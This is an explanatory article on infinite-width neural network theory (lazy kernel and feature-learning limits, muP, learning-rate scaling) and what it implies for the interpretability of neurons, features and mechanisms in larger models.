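# Does infinite-width theory predict that larger neural networks are more or less interpretable?

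## Width, infinite limits and three meanings of interpretable

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure tunes on examples. Infinite-width theory studies what such a network becomes as its layers grow wider without limit. Interpretability is the study of what the parts of a trained network represent and how they combine to produce an answer. In principle, a theorem about width could be used to predict whether a larger network will be easier or harder to understand before anyone trains it. However, there is more than one infinite-width limit, and researchers mean more than one thing by "interpretable".

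### Neurons, layers and activations

A network processes its input in layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the results and passes the total through a fixed function to produce its output, called its activation. A common choice of function is ReLU, which turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. For example, if a ReLU neuron with weights 2 and −1 receives the numbers 3 and 1, the total is 5 and so is the activation. If it receives 1 and 4, the total is −2 and the activation is 0. The layers between input and output are hidden layers, and the number of neurons in a hidden layer is its width, N. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them in small steps to reduce the network's error (the loss).

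Transformers, the networks behind current language models, keep a running list of numbers for each word-piece, or token. Every layer reads this list, called the residual stream, and adds to it. Attention layers move information between tokens, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) transform it one token at a time. "Neuron" here means a hidden unit of an MLP layer, as in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). A wider transformer has both more of these neurons and more numbers in each token's residual stream.

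Much of the theory concerns not single activations but a table of averages, the activation kernel. For two inputs x and x′, multiply each neuron's activation on x by its activation on x′, and average over the layer:

K(x, x′) = (1/N) [h₁(x)h₁(x′) + h₂(x)h₂(x′) + … + h_N(x)h_N(x′)]

Suppose four neurons have activations (2, 0, 1, 1) on one photo of a cat, (2, 0, 1, 0) on another, and (0, 3, 0, 1) on a photo of a car. The kernel entry for the two cat photos is (4 + 0 + 1 + 0)/4 = 1.25. The entry for the first cat photo and the car photo is 0.25. So the kernel records which inputs the layer represents similarly.

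The kernel does not record which neuron does what. Suppose one layer with two neurons has activations (1, 0) for a cat and (0, 1) for a car, while another has (0.6, 0.8) for the cat and (−0.8, 0.6) for the car. (Many current models use activation functions that allow negative values.) Both layers have the same kernel, but only the first has a separate neuron for each subject.

### Features, superposition and circuits

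A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "contains a car" or "is in French". Researchers usually model a feature as a direction in activation space, which has one axis per neuron. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, write a layer's activations as a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by the feature's current strength. Researchers can read a feature by projecting the activations onto its direction. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, also ask for a causal test, in which strengthening or suppressing the feature should change the network's behaviour in the matching way.

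A neuron is monosemantic if it responds to one feature. Barez and colleagues describe a neuron that is strongly active on the word "blue", stays near zero otherwise, and shifts the output towards or away from blue things when somebody changes it by hand. A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated features. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) revisits the best-known example, a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

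Superposition, the storage of more features than there are dimensions, can produce polysemantic neurons. Elhage and colleagues trained a tiny network to store five features in two dimensions and recover them through a ReLU. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so if one feature is present at strength 1, a plain projection gives each neighbour a false reading, called interference, of cos 72° ≈ 0.31. The two farther directions get readings of about −0.81, which a ReLU removes. Storing the extra features is worth the interference when features are rare, because two of them seldom occur together.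 Superposition can also store far more features in high dimensions, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

Superposition forces some neurons to be polysemantic, but neurons can also be polysemantic without it. The layer above with activations (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6) represents two features with two neurons and without interference, yet both neurons respond to both features. The Alignment Forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* makes this distinction and also reports that, in toy tasks, networks wide enough to reach zero loss still tended to settle on polysemantic solutions. Researchers dispute how much of the polysemanticity in real language models comes from superposition.

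Finally, a circuit is a set of network parts that together carry out an identifiable computation. In a small invented example, a "wheel" neuron and a "windscreen" neuron both feed a "car" neuron. A real example is the induction circuit of language models, which has two attention heads. One marks each token with the token before it, and the other uses those marks to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever followed.

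### Why theorists let the width go to infinity

Before training, the neurons in a layer are independent random draws from the same distribution. Each entry of the activation kernel is an average over these neurons, so by the law of large numbers it varies less as the layer gets wider. The same thing happens with a fair coin: seven heads in ten tosses is unsurprising, but in ten thousand tosses the share of heads will almost certainly lie within 0.02 of one half. If the products being averaged have a standard deviation of 2, the kernel entry will typically differ from its expected value by 2/√N, where N is the number of neurons. That is 0.2 for a hundred neurons and 0.02 for ten thousand. At infinite width, the entry is a fixed number that a theorist can calculate.

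Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, compare this with the gas law PV = nRT. Physicists derive the law for infinitely many particles, but it describes real gases well, even though nobody knows where any particular molecule is. Similarly, an infinitely wide layer has a mean-field description, in which theorists follow the probability distribution of a typical neuron through training rather than each individual neuron. Training couples the neurons to one another, so the coin-toss argument needs more care. Training also leads to two kinds of limit, one in which hidden layers stay at their random start and one in which they learn.

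This is a drawback for interpretability, since many researchers want to interpret individual neurons, but a distribution over neurons can still have structure. For example, it might have one cluster of neurons that respond to cats, making up 30% of the layer, and another that responds to cars. A theorist could then predict that about three in ten neurons respond to cats, but not whether neuron 4,071 is one of them. The kernel alone would not support even that prediction, as the two-neuron example shows. How useful a result is for interpretability therefore depends a good deal on whether it is about the distribution or only the kernel.

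Any argument from infinite width to the inside of an actual model assumes that an infinite network is a fair model of a real one. Simon and colleagues call this assumption the Discretization Hypothesis. It holds that practical networks are noisy finite approximations to infinite ones, much as a computer approximates a continuous fluid on a grid of points. Simon and colleagues say that nobody has yet made the hypothesis precise or proved it.

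### Three things "interpretable" can mean

Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and people monitor the models by reading it. Whether this reasoning is informative is a separate question from whether the network's internal structure is interpretable, and a network could do well on one and badly on the other. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, makes the same distinction for Anthropic's interpretability team between reading what a model writes and inspecting its activations. He reports growing concern about reading the written reasoning, because more of the models' thinking now happens outside the text.

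Even when applied only to internal structure, "interpretable" covers several aims. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve some other practical goal. This definition gives the purpose of understanding but leaves open what a network would have to look like inside for anyone to understand it. There are three candidates for that internal structure.

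The most convenient kind of interpretability would be readable neurons, where each neuron responds to one thing and a researcher can go through a layer neuron by neuron. This only makes sense where the neuron axes are special, as they are in an MLP, because the activation function acts on each neuron separately. In the residual stream nothing singles out one axis over another, so there is no reason to expect a feature to lie along one. Whether a neuron "responds to one thing" can also depend on whether we look at its inputs or its effect on the output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active for a question about a password-cracking tool and for a question about the author of the fourth Gospel. It looks polysemantic judged by its inputs, but the tool is called John the Ripper, and in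 both cases the neuron pushes the model towards the word "John".

Features can be separable even when they run across many neurons, as long as one can tell them apart with little interference. Elhage and colleagues give an exact criterion for the ideal case. If the columns of a matrix W are the feature directions, the product WᵀW contains the overlaps between every pair of directions, and when it is invertible, one can recover every feature's strength exactly from the activations. It is never invertible when there are more features than dimensions. Separability then becomes a matter of degree. Small overlaps and rare features may still allow good recovery, which researchers attempt with sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. In the hierarchy of Elhage and colleagues, alignment with neurons is stricter than freedom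 from superposition, so a layer can have perfectly separable features and no readable neurons.

The last meaning concerns the network's computation rather than its parts. A network has a short, recurring mechanism if a brief description explains how it does a task, and the same description holds after retraining from a different random start or at a different width. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small transformer that learned modular addition (adding as on a clock face) using Fourier transforms. Researchers recognised this method only afterwards, but it gives a compact description of what the network's weights do. Barez and colleagues separate a weak claim, that networks arrive at the same algorithms, from a strong one, that their internal representations also converge. They find the weak claim better supported, and a short, recurring mechanism requires only that one.

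One of these properties can improve while another gets worse. For example, a team might train three networks to detect cars in photos that may also show cats or dice. The two-neuron network represents a cat as (1, 0), a car as (0, 1) and dice as (0.71, 0.71). The four-neuron network represents a cat as (½, ½, ½, ½), a car as (½, ½, −½, −½) and dice as (½, −½, ½, −½), which are three directions at right angles to one another. The 300-neuron network has a separate neuron for each of 100 kinds of cat, 100 kinds of car and 100 kinds of dice.

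| Width | Things each neuron responds to | False "car" reading on a photo of dice | Neurons in the rule for "car" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2 | 0.71 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| 300 | 1 | 0 | 100 |

Going from two neurons to four makes the features separable but the neurons less readable. Going from four to 300 makes every neuron readable, but the rule for "car" becomes a list of a hundred neurons. If a second training run divides cars by make instead of colour, the list is useless there. One could shorten it to "any car neuron", but only after checking all hundred. In the four-neuron network, the individual neurons are hard to read, but "project onto the car direction" fully describes the rule, and this description still holds after retraining even if the direction itself changes.

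The 300-neuron case is plausible. Cammarata trained versions of an improved InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that larger networks have many neurons for specific cars where smaller ones have a single neuron for cars in general. Shone and Dunlap found that making a language model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though these are still readable in that they generally represent concepts related to the fact.

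### Wider is not the same as larger

Infinite-width theory in its basic form changes only the width N and holds everything else fixed, including the training data, the number of layers and the amount of training. But a new model in a commercial family normally has more and wider layers, more training data and a longer training run.

Two neighbouring hidden layers of width N have N² weights between them, so doubling the width quadruples the number of weights. The usual rule for compute-optimal training increases the data in proportion to the number of weights, so a model twice as wide also gets about four times the data. Simon and colleagues point out that a limit with infinitely many weights and a fixed dataset cannot reproduce how loss falls across real model sizes, because a network in that limit can fit its data perfectly. When data and width grow together, the outcome may depend on the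 ratio between them, which a limit in width alone does not capture. More data can also contain more features for the network to represent.

Theorists also study infinite-depth limits. To keep the residual stream from growing without bound, they scale each layer's contribution in proportion to either 1/depth or 1/√depth. With 1/depth scaling, the residual stream changes smoothly from layer to layer, while with 1/√depth scaling it moves like a random walk. According to Simon and colleagues, the two scalings lead to qualitatively different solutions in transformers, and it is not yet clear which matters more. So even a firm result about width would not settle what happens when a model gets wider and deeper at once.

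Comparisons of published models mix the effect of width with the effects of other differences, such as depth. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open language models must keep active on each token to hold the rise in loss to at most 2.9%. From the smallest to the largest model in Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 because the total number of neurons grew 36-fold. The larger model therefore looks easier to interpret by share but much harder by count. The count doesn't measure width either, since it adds up neurons over all layers. In a pair of Granite models that inneratom-ai compared, most of the increase came from the larger model having more layers.

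## How output scaling decides whether hidden layers learn

If an engineer doubles the width of a network and changes nothing else, the output layer adds up twice as many terms, and each training step changes the output more. To compensate, the engineer has to shrink a multiplier on the output, the initial weights, or the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. A parameterization is a rule for how all three change with width. The choice of parameterization determines whether the hidden layers of a very wide network learn anything.

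### One training step

The effect already appears in a network with one hidden layer and a single output:

f(x) = N^(−c) × [a₁φ(w₁·x) + a₂φ(w₂·x) + … + a_Nφ(w_N·x)]

Here wᵢ is the list of neuron i's incoming weights, φ is the activation function, and aᵢ is the weight from that neuron to the output. All weights start as random numbers of about size 1, equally likely to be positive or negative. The exponent c sets how strongly the output shrinks as the network gets wider. The calculation below simplifies one in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (Yang and Hu, 2020).

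Before training, the N terms have random signs and mostly cancel, so their sum is about √N and the output is about N^(1/2−c). So c must be at least 1/2, or the output of an untrained network would grow without bound as N increases.

Gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to its effect on the output. For the incoming weights of neuron i, that effect is N^(−c) aᵢ φ′(wᵢ·x) x, where φ′ is the slope of the activation function. If the learning rate is η and the error is about 1, each hidden weight moves by

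Δw ≈ η N^(−c)

This movement changes neuron i's contribution to the output by about η N^(−2c) aᵢ² φ′(wᵢ·x)² |x|². Because aᵢ is squared, its sign no longer matters. All N neurons push the output in the same direction, and nothing cancels:

Δf ≈ N × η N^(−2c) = η N^(1−2c)

A useful step should change the output by a fixed amount at any width, which requires η ≈ N^(2c−1). Putting this learning rate back into the first formula gives

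Δw ≈ N^(2c−1) × N^(−c) = N^(c−1)

At c = 1/2, each hidden weight moves by 1/√N, which vanishes as the network gets wider. At c = 1, it moves by an amount that doesn't depend on width. For c between 1/2 and 1, the movement vanishes more slowly, and for c above 1 it grows without bound. The table shows orders of magnitude for a single step.

| Width N | Learning rate at c = 1/2 | Movement of each hidden weight at c = 1/2 | Learning rate at c = 1 | Movement of each hidden weight at c = 1 |
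| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 1 | 0.1 | 100 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.01 | 10,000 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 0.001 | 1,000,000 | 1 |

With a million neurons and c = 1/2, each neuron moves by 0.001 and the multiplier is also 0.001, so each neuron contributes a millionth to the change in output. At c = 1, each neuron moves by 1 and the multiplier is a millionth, so the output changes by the same total amount. The hidden layer, however, barely changes in a step at c = 1/2 and changes a lot at c = 1. The learning rate of a million at c = 1 doesn't produce huge steps, because it multiplies gradients of about a millionth.

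The limit at c = 1/2 is called the kernel or "lazy" limit, and the limit at c = 1 is called the feature-learning or "rich" limit. In a lazy network, the hidden layer keeps the features it had at random initialization. The activation kernel also stays nearly constant, since each entry changes by only about 1/√N.

The same contrast appears at modest widths. Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment in which a network with 200 hidden neurons learns to imitate a "teacher" network with three. With an output multiplier of 0.1/200, the hidden weights grew and clustered around the directions of the teacher's three neurons. With a multiplier of 30/200, the loss also fell, but the hidden weights barely moved. The division is sharp only at infinite width, and a finite network can lie anywhere between the two extremes.

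### Deep networks and muP

A neuron beyond the first hidden layer adds up N inputs instead of a fixed number. Microsoft Research's *On infinitely wide neural networks that exhibit feature learning* explains that the terms from random weights mostly cancel in such a sum, while changes made by training add up because they are correlated with the inputs. For example, suppose a neuron has 10,000 inputs of about size 1. Random weights of size 0.01 give a total of about 1, but training can also shift the total by 1 by changing each weight by just 0.0001.

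A hidden weight that starts at about 1/√N therefore has to move by only 1/N for its layer to learn. This movement vanishes relative to the weight's starting size as the network gets wider, so small changes in the weights between hidden layers do not show that training is lazy. To tell whether it is lazy, one has to look at the activations.

Yang and Hu designed the Maximal Update Parameterization (muP) to make the activations of every hidden layer change by a fixed amount. The table compares muP with the neural tangent parameterization, the deep version of c = 1/2. The entries, from *How Width Scaling Affects Neural Networks* (Haas, 2025), show how each quantity scales with width under plain gradient descent.

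| Weights | Initial size, neural tangent | Initial size, muP | Learning rate, neural tangent | Learning rate, muP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Input to first hidden layer | 1 | 1 | 1 | N |
| Hidden layer to hidden layer | 1/√N | 1/√N | 1/N | 1 |
| Last hidden layer to output | 1/√N | 1/N | 1/N | 1/N |

Under muP, the output weights start √N times smaller, which shrinks the gradients in all earlier layers to about 1/N. The weights between hidden layers need to move by 1/N, so their learning rate is 1. Each neuron in the first layer adds up only a fixed number of inputs, so the input weights need to move by 1, which requires a learning rate of N. The output weights have gradients of about 1 but need to move by only 1/N, so their learning rate is 1/N. In a network with one hidden layer, these rules reduce to the case c = 1.

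Yang and Hu examined every parameterization that scales each layer's multiplier and initial weights, and the overall learning rate, by powers of N, and found no third kind of limit. They excluded unstable rules, under which activations or outputs grow without bound as N increases, and trivial ones, under which the output never changes. Under any remaining rule, the activations of the last hidden layer change by about N^(−r), where r is zero or more and depends on the chosen powers. The layer learns if r is zero. Otherwise, the network trains as a kernel method, meaning that each step changes the output on x by the learning rate times the error times a fixed number that depends only on x and the training example.

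Yang and Hu proved that, in this family, hidden activations cannot rotate during training without changing the activation kernel, and a frozen network's output cannot evolve in a more complicated way than a kernel method allows. The definitions alone do not rule out either case. The proof applies to fully connected networks with a tanh or smoothed ReLU activation function, and to a number of training steps that does not grow with width. *Tensor Programs IVb* (2023) extends the classification to adaptive optimizers such as Adam, which adjust each weight's step to the recent size of its gradients. With these optimizers, the lazy side is a nonlinear relative of the kernel method, but the division into two sides remains.

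Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2024), in *Infinite Limits of Neural Networks*, a post for Harvard's Kempner Institute, compared the two rules on image classifiers. They trained a convolutional network with 64 channels per layer for a few epochs on the CIFAR-10 images, treating the number of channels as the width. They set up both rules so that this network would train identically under either, and then widened it. As the network got wider, its loss on test images rose under the neural tangent rule and fell under muP. This shows that the effect of widening a network depends on the parameterization. Atanasov and colleagues kept all other settings fixed, so the comparison doesn't show how well the neural tangent networks could do after retuning.

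### Which side ordinary training is on

Most practitioners have used standard parameterization instead of either rule. Weights start at about 1/√N, and all layers share one learning rate, which the practitioner retunes for each model size. In theory, this should put their networks in the lazy regime. Yang and Hu showed that one training step changes the output by about ηN, so the learning rate η has to shrink as 1/N to keep the output from growing without bound as N increases. Hidden activations then change by only about 1/√N.

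But networks trained this way do learn features. *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (2026) offers two plausible reasons: real networks have finite width, and practitioners take larger steps than the infinite-width analysis allows.

Haas, Bordt and colleagues (2025), in *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling*, found that the best learning rates often fell roughly as 1/√N, much more slowly than the 1/N that infinite-width theory predicts. They also found that finite width is not enough to explain this gap. If the gap came from finite-width errors building up over many layers or steps, it should be small in a shallow network that sees its data only once, but it was larger there. This leaves open why such large learning rates don't destabilize training.

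Haas and colleagues' main explanation is the loss function. With a learning rate of 1/√N, the outputs of a network with N = 10,000 neurons per layer grow to around 100. Under squared error, the error signal is the output minus the target, so it also grows to around 100. This makes the next step far too large, and training diverges. Classifiers and language models normally use cross-entropy loss, which first converts the outputs into probabilities. The error signal is the probability minus the target, so it is never larger than 1 in magnitude, however large the outputs become.

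Haas and colleagues derived three learning-rate regimes for plain gradient descent with cross-entropy on a network of width N. If the learning rate shrinks as 1/N or faster, training is stable but the hidden layers stop learning as width grows. If it shrinks more slowly than 1/√N, activations and gradients diverge. In between, the outputs grow with width but the activations and gradients remain stable, which they call "controlled divergence". At exactly 1/√N, the layers after the first keep learning even at infinite width. As in muP, gradients between hidden layers are about 1/√N, so a learning rate of 1/√N moves each weight by the required 1/N. Under squared error there is no middle regime.

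This means that a network can learn features in an infinite-width limit outside Yang and Hu's classification. It is consistent with their theorem, which covers only rules that keep the outputs bounded. The limit is strange because, as width grows, the network's predictions on its training examples become completely certain after a single step. The first layer also freezes, since its activations change by only about 1/N, so the later layers learn on top of random features.

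The experiments support most of this account. Haas and colleagues trained fully connected networks up to width 16,384 on images, and GPT-style language models up to width 4,096, or 1.4 billion weights. With plain gradient descent, the largest stable learning rate fell at close to 1/√N under cross-entropy and 1/N under squared error, as predicted. In the image networks, hidden-layer updates already scaled as predicted at width 512. They also predicted that squared error would do badly under standard parameterization, where it stops hidden layers from learning, but not under muP. Results from eight-layer networks on three image datasets matched this prediction.

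The explanation is less complete for Adam, the optimizer that developers of language models normally use. Adam roughly normalizes the gradients, which already guards against some blow-ups, and it lets hidden layers learn at a learning rate proportional to 1/N. But the best learning rate for the language models fell more slowly, closer to 1/√N, unless Haas and colleagues removed the trainable scale factors in the normalization layers. So cross-entropy is one of several factors that make large learning rates work in language models. In both cases, the hidden layers after the first learn.

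### muP in large models

Developers adopt muP mainly to save money. Finding the best learning rate for a large model by trial and error is expensive, so *Tensor Programs V* (2022) proposed finding it on a narrow model and reusing it on a wide one. *Let's Scale Step by Step* (2026) found that under muP, the best learning rate for a model with 0.24 billion weights was still the best at 8 billion, while under standard parameterization it drifted as the models got wider. The method works best for width. *u-μP* (2024), which tests a modified muP, found that the best learning rate stayed constant across widths but drifted somewhat with depth.

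*Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) collects the public evidence on who uses muP. Many language models with published training recipes have used variants of it, including Cerebras-GPT, MiniCPM, Falcon-H1 and Cohere's Command A. There are only hints about commercial models with secret recipes. Meta used an internal technique called MetaP for Llama 4, the configuration files of xAI's Grok-2 suggest that it used muP, and OpenAI's GPT-4 report cites a muP paper that OpenAI staff co-wrote. Other developers use related rules. The *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) says that the model's developers tuned their settings at width 768 and transferred them to a model eight times as wide, with separate learning rates and initial weight sizes for different layers.

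A model that uses muP's learning rates does not necessarily behave like muP's infinite-width limit. The derivation assumes that weight changes stay aligned with the activations they act on, but Kosson and colleagues found that this holds only briefly at the start of language-model training. The theory takes width to be larger than everything else, while each of their training steps averaged over about a million tokens, far more than the network's width. For most of training, the rate of learning depended instead on weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step. They argue that muP mainly makes the start of training gentler. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) likewise describes muP's benefit as mostly confined to early training.

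Haas and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion, finding that alignment barely depended on width even after about 2,000 batches. The two results may be compatible, because Haas and colleagues measured the alignment of all the weight changes accumulated since the start of training, using a different measure of size, while Kosson and colleagues looked at individual updates.

The dispute is about what lets a learning rate transfer across widths, not about whether hidden layers learn. Kosson and colleagues found that, with a suitable form of weight decay, hidden representations kept changing at a similar relative rate in narrow and wide language models. In a lazy network, that rate would fall towards zero as width increased.

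## The kernel limit, where hidden layers stay random

The hidden layers of practical networks do learn, but the limit in which they stay random is the one theorists can solve exactly. In that limit, theorists can write down what a trained network will predict without training it, but training does not visibly change any hidden neuron.

### From a random network to kernel regression

In the network with one hidden layer and c = 1/2, the output before training is a sum of N independent random terms divided by √N. By the central limit theorem, this output is Gaussian (follows a bell curve) across random starts. The network's outputs on several inputs are jointly Gaussian, with covariances given by the activation kernel. Such a random function is called a Gaussian process. *Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) proves the same for deep networks, where each layer's kernel is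 a fixed function of the previous layer's kernel.

To describe training, Jacot and colleagues introduced a second kernel, the neural tangent kernel. It measures how much a training step on input x′ changes the output on input x:

Θ(x, x′) = sum over all weights θ of (∂f(x)/∂θ) × (∂f(x′)/∂θ)

If a change in the weights tends to move the outputs on two photos in the same direction, the entry for those photos is large, and training on one also changes the answer for the other. For the network with one hidden layer, the kernel has two parts:

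Θ(x, x′) = (1/N) Σ φ(wᵢ·x)φ(wᵢ·x′) + (1/N) Σ aᵢ² φ′(wᵢ·x)φ′(wᵢ·x′)(x·x′)

The first part, the activation kernel, comes from training the output weights, and the second comes from training the hidden weights. Both are averages over neurons, so at infinite width they are fixed numbers, and the tiny weight movements of lazy training don't change them. Jacot and colleagues proved that the kernel also stays constant in deep fully connected networks with smooth activation functions.

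A constant kernel means that the network behaves like its linear approximation around the starting weights θ⁰:

f_lin(x) = f₀(x) + Σ (∂f₀(x)/∂θ)(θ − θ⁰)

Here f₀ is the untrained network. The approximation is still a complicated function of x, but it is linear in the weights, so training it is ordinary linear regression with the derivatives as input variables. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019) proved in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* that the real network stays within about 1/√N of this approximation throughout training if the learning rate is below a threshold.

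With squared error, a small training step changes the output on x by

Δf(x) = η Σ Θ(x, xᵢ)(yᵢ − f(xᵢ))

where the sum runs over the training examples xᵢ with labels yᵢ. Repeating this step until the training error is zero gives kernel regression. Averaged over random starts, the final prediction is

f(x) = A₁(x)y₁ + A₂(x)y₂ + … + A_n(x)y_n, with A(x) = Θ(x, X)Θ(X, X)⁻¹

Θ(X, X) is the table of kernel entries between training examples, and Θ(x, X) is the list of kernel entries between x and each training example. An individual network also has a random term left over from f₀, and this term is zero on the training examples.

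### What one can read off, and what is missing

Suppose the training set has one cat, labelled +1, and one car, labelled −1. Each has a kernel entry of 1 with itself, and the entry between them is 0.5. A new photo has entries of 0.9 with the cat and 0.6 with the car. The formula gives weights of 0.8 and 0.2, so the average prediction is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The weights also give the exact influence of each label. Changing the cat's label from +1 to 0 would lower the prediction by 0.8.

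The kernel also determines the order in which the network learns. Any set of errors on the training examples splits into patterns, the eigenvectors of Θ(X, X), and each pattern shrinks as e^(−ηλt), where λ is its eigenvalue and t is the training time. In the example, the error that the cat and the car share has eigenvalue 1.5 and the difference between their errors has eigenvalue 0.5, so the network corrects the shared error at three times the rate of the difference. Each pattern extends to new inputs as an eigenfunction of the kernel.

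Jacot and colleagues computed the leading eigenvalues for 512 images of handwritten digits, using a network of width 10,000. The largest was 0.0457, for a nearly constant function, and the next was 0.00108, for the first pattern that distinguishes between digits. A kernel network would therefore learn the overall average about 42 times as fast as this second pattern. They then trained networks of width 100, 1,000 and 10,000 on a target that differed from the starting function only by the second pattern. Wider networks followed the predicted path more closely.

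The neurons, by contrast, are as uninformative after training as before it. Suppose 100 unrelated features each have their own input axis and appear one at a time. A ReLU neuron with random weights responds to about half of them, and in this limit it still does after training. Widening the layer only adds more neurons of the same kind. The kernel limit is therefore close to the worst case for reading individual neurons.

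Features may still be separable, since a random layer can keep different inputs well apart. But anything a researcher can read from the hidden activations after training was equally readable before. *Why is AI hard and Physics simple?* (Roberts, 2021) compares an infinitely wide network of this kind to one without hidden layers, because its intermediate representations don't depend on the training data.

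The formula makes a network's mechanism only partly interpretable. It is short, and it holds for every random start and every sufficiently large width. However, applying it to a network trained on a million images means listing a million weights for each prediction, and the list contains no intermediate step such as "has wheels". These networks are among the best understood if understanding a network only means being able to predict its behaviour. But a researcher would learn nothing from the formula about whether a network represents a particular concept or how it uses that concept.

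### Targets that a fixed kernel learns badly

The kernel limit also fails as a model of what real networks can learn. The standard example is parity, the product of a set of bits that are each +1 or −1. Suppose each input has 100 random bits and the label is the product of five of them, which can be chosen in about 75 million ways. According to *The Eigenlearning Framework* (2021), the parities are eigenfunctions of any kernel that depends only on the lengths of two inputs and the angle between them, as the neural tangent kernel of a fully connected network does. All parities of five bits have the same eigenvalue, so the kernel has no bias toward the right set.

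A counting argument shows how many examples this takes. After training on n examples, the learned part of the prediction is a combination of n functions, one per example. The 75 million parities are all uncorrelated with one another, so n functions can capture at most n/75,000,000 of each on average. Learning the right one accurately therefore takes around 75 million examples. If the size of the set grows with the number of bits, up to half of them, the number of examples needed grows faster than any fixed power of the number of bits. The parity of all the bits is also hard to learn. With 20 bits, the bound in *The Eigenlearning Framework* implies that a mean squared error below 0.01 takes at least 472,000 examples, when only about 1.05 million different inputs exist.

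This alone does not show that feature learning helps, because a version of gradient descent on ReLU networks with one hidden layer also fails on any fixed parity above a certain size, as Shoshani and Shamir (2025) proved in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*. Feature learning outperforms kernel methods when the inputs contain a clue about which bits matter. *Quantifying the Benefit of Using Differentiable Learning over Tangent Kernels* (2021) describes such a case, due to Daniely and Malach. With n input bits, a two-layer network whose size is polynomial in n reaches a small error in polynomially many steps. Any kernel method of polynomial dimension and norm has a loss of at least 1/3, where always answering zero gives a loss of 1. *Provable Guarantees for Neural Networks via Gradient Feature Learning* (2023) also finds that networks can learn parities from structured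 inputs by gradient descent.

Modular addition shows the same weakness. Suppose a fully connected network adds hours on a 12-hour clock, and each of the two numbers has its own set of 12 input neurons, one of which is on. The kernel entry for two sums depends only on how many numbers they share in the same position. If 7 + 8 = 3 is missing from the training set, the most similar training examples share either the 7 or the 8, such as 7 + 1 = 8 and 4 + 8 = 12. None of them has the answer 3, because changing only one number always changes the sum. So a kernel network can memorize its training sums, but they tend to lower its score for the right answer to a new one. Networks that learn features can instead find the Fourier method, which also works on new sums.

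Simon and colleagues say that linearized networks often overestimate how much data a task needs. They also cite evidence that fine-tuning a language model (training it further on a narrower task) is close to linear. In that case the derivatives come from a pretrained network, so the fixed features are learned rather than random.

### The ratio of depth to width

At finite width, even a network with the neural tangent parameterization learns some features. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (Roberts and Yaida, 2021), based on research with Boris Hanin, treats a real network as a small deviation from the infinite one. The method starts from the Gaussian description and adds corrections in powers of 1/N, where N is the width. The first correction adds dependencies among groups of four neurons that pairwise covariances don't capture. It accumulates across layers, so its size is about L/N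 after L layers.

In this theory, hidden layers learn representations only if L/N is above zero. Differences between random starts also grow with L/N, and when they are large, signals tend to explode or vanish as they pass through the network. Roberts therefore concludes that successful networks have a small but nonzero L/N. An experiment by Jacot and colleagues with four-layer networks fits the claim that hidden layers need a nonzero L/N to learn. After 200 training steps, the neural tangent kernel had visibly grown at width 500 but had hardly changed at width 10,000.

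If width grows faster than depth, the ratio of depth to width shrinks. A network with 32 layers of width 4,096 has a ratio of 1/128. Doubling the number of layers and making each eight times as wide gives 1/512, so the leading correction is a quarter as large, although the network has far more weights. Continued scaling of this kind would leave the hidden layers nearly random, with very little in them to interpret.

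However, this prediction doesn't hold under muP, or with the large learning rates that cross-entropy loss allows. So if the depth-to-width ratio falls as the language models in a family get larger, that isn't by itself evidence that the larger models learn fewer features.

### Sparse autoencoders on untrained transformers

An untrained network has no learned features, so it is a useful control for tools that are supposed to find them. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) used this control with the Pythia language models, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They fitted sparse autoencoders to the trained models, to the same models before training, and to copies with freshly randomized weights. As a further control, they gave the trained models a new random vector for every occurrence of every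 token, which destroys the input's structure.

The scoring was automated. For each sampled dictionary direction, a language model wrote a description based on texts that activated the direction, then used the description to judge whether highlighted tokens in other texts activated it too. In many settings, the random transformers scored about as well as the trained ones, while the control scored near chance. The smallest random models did relatively badly, but the gap between random and trained models narrowed as the models got larger.

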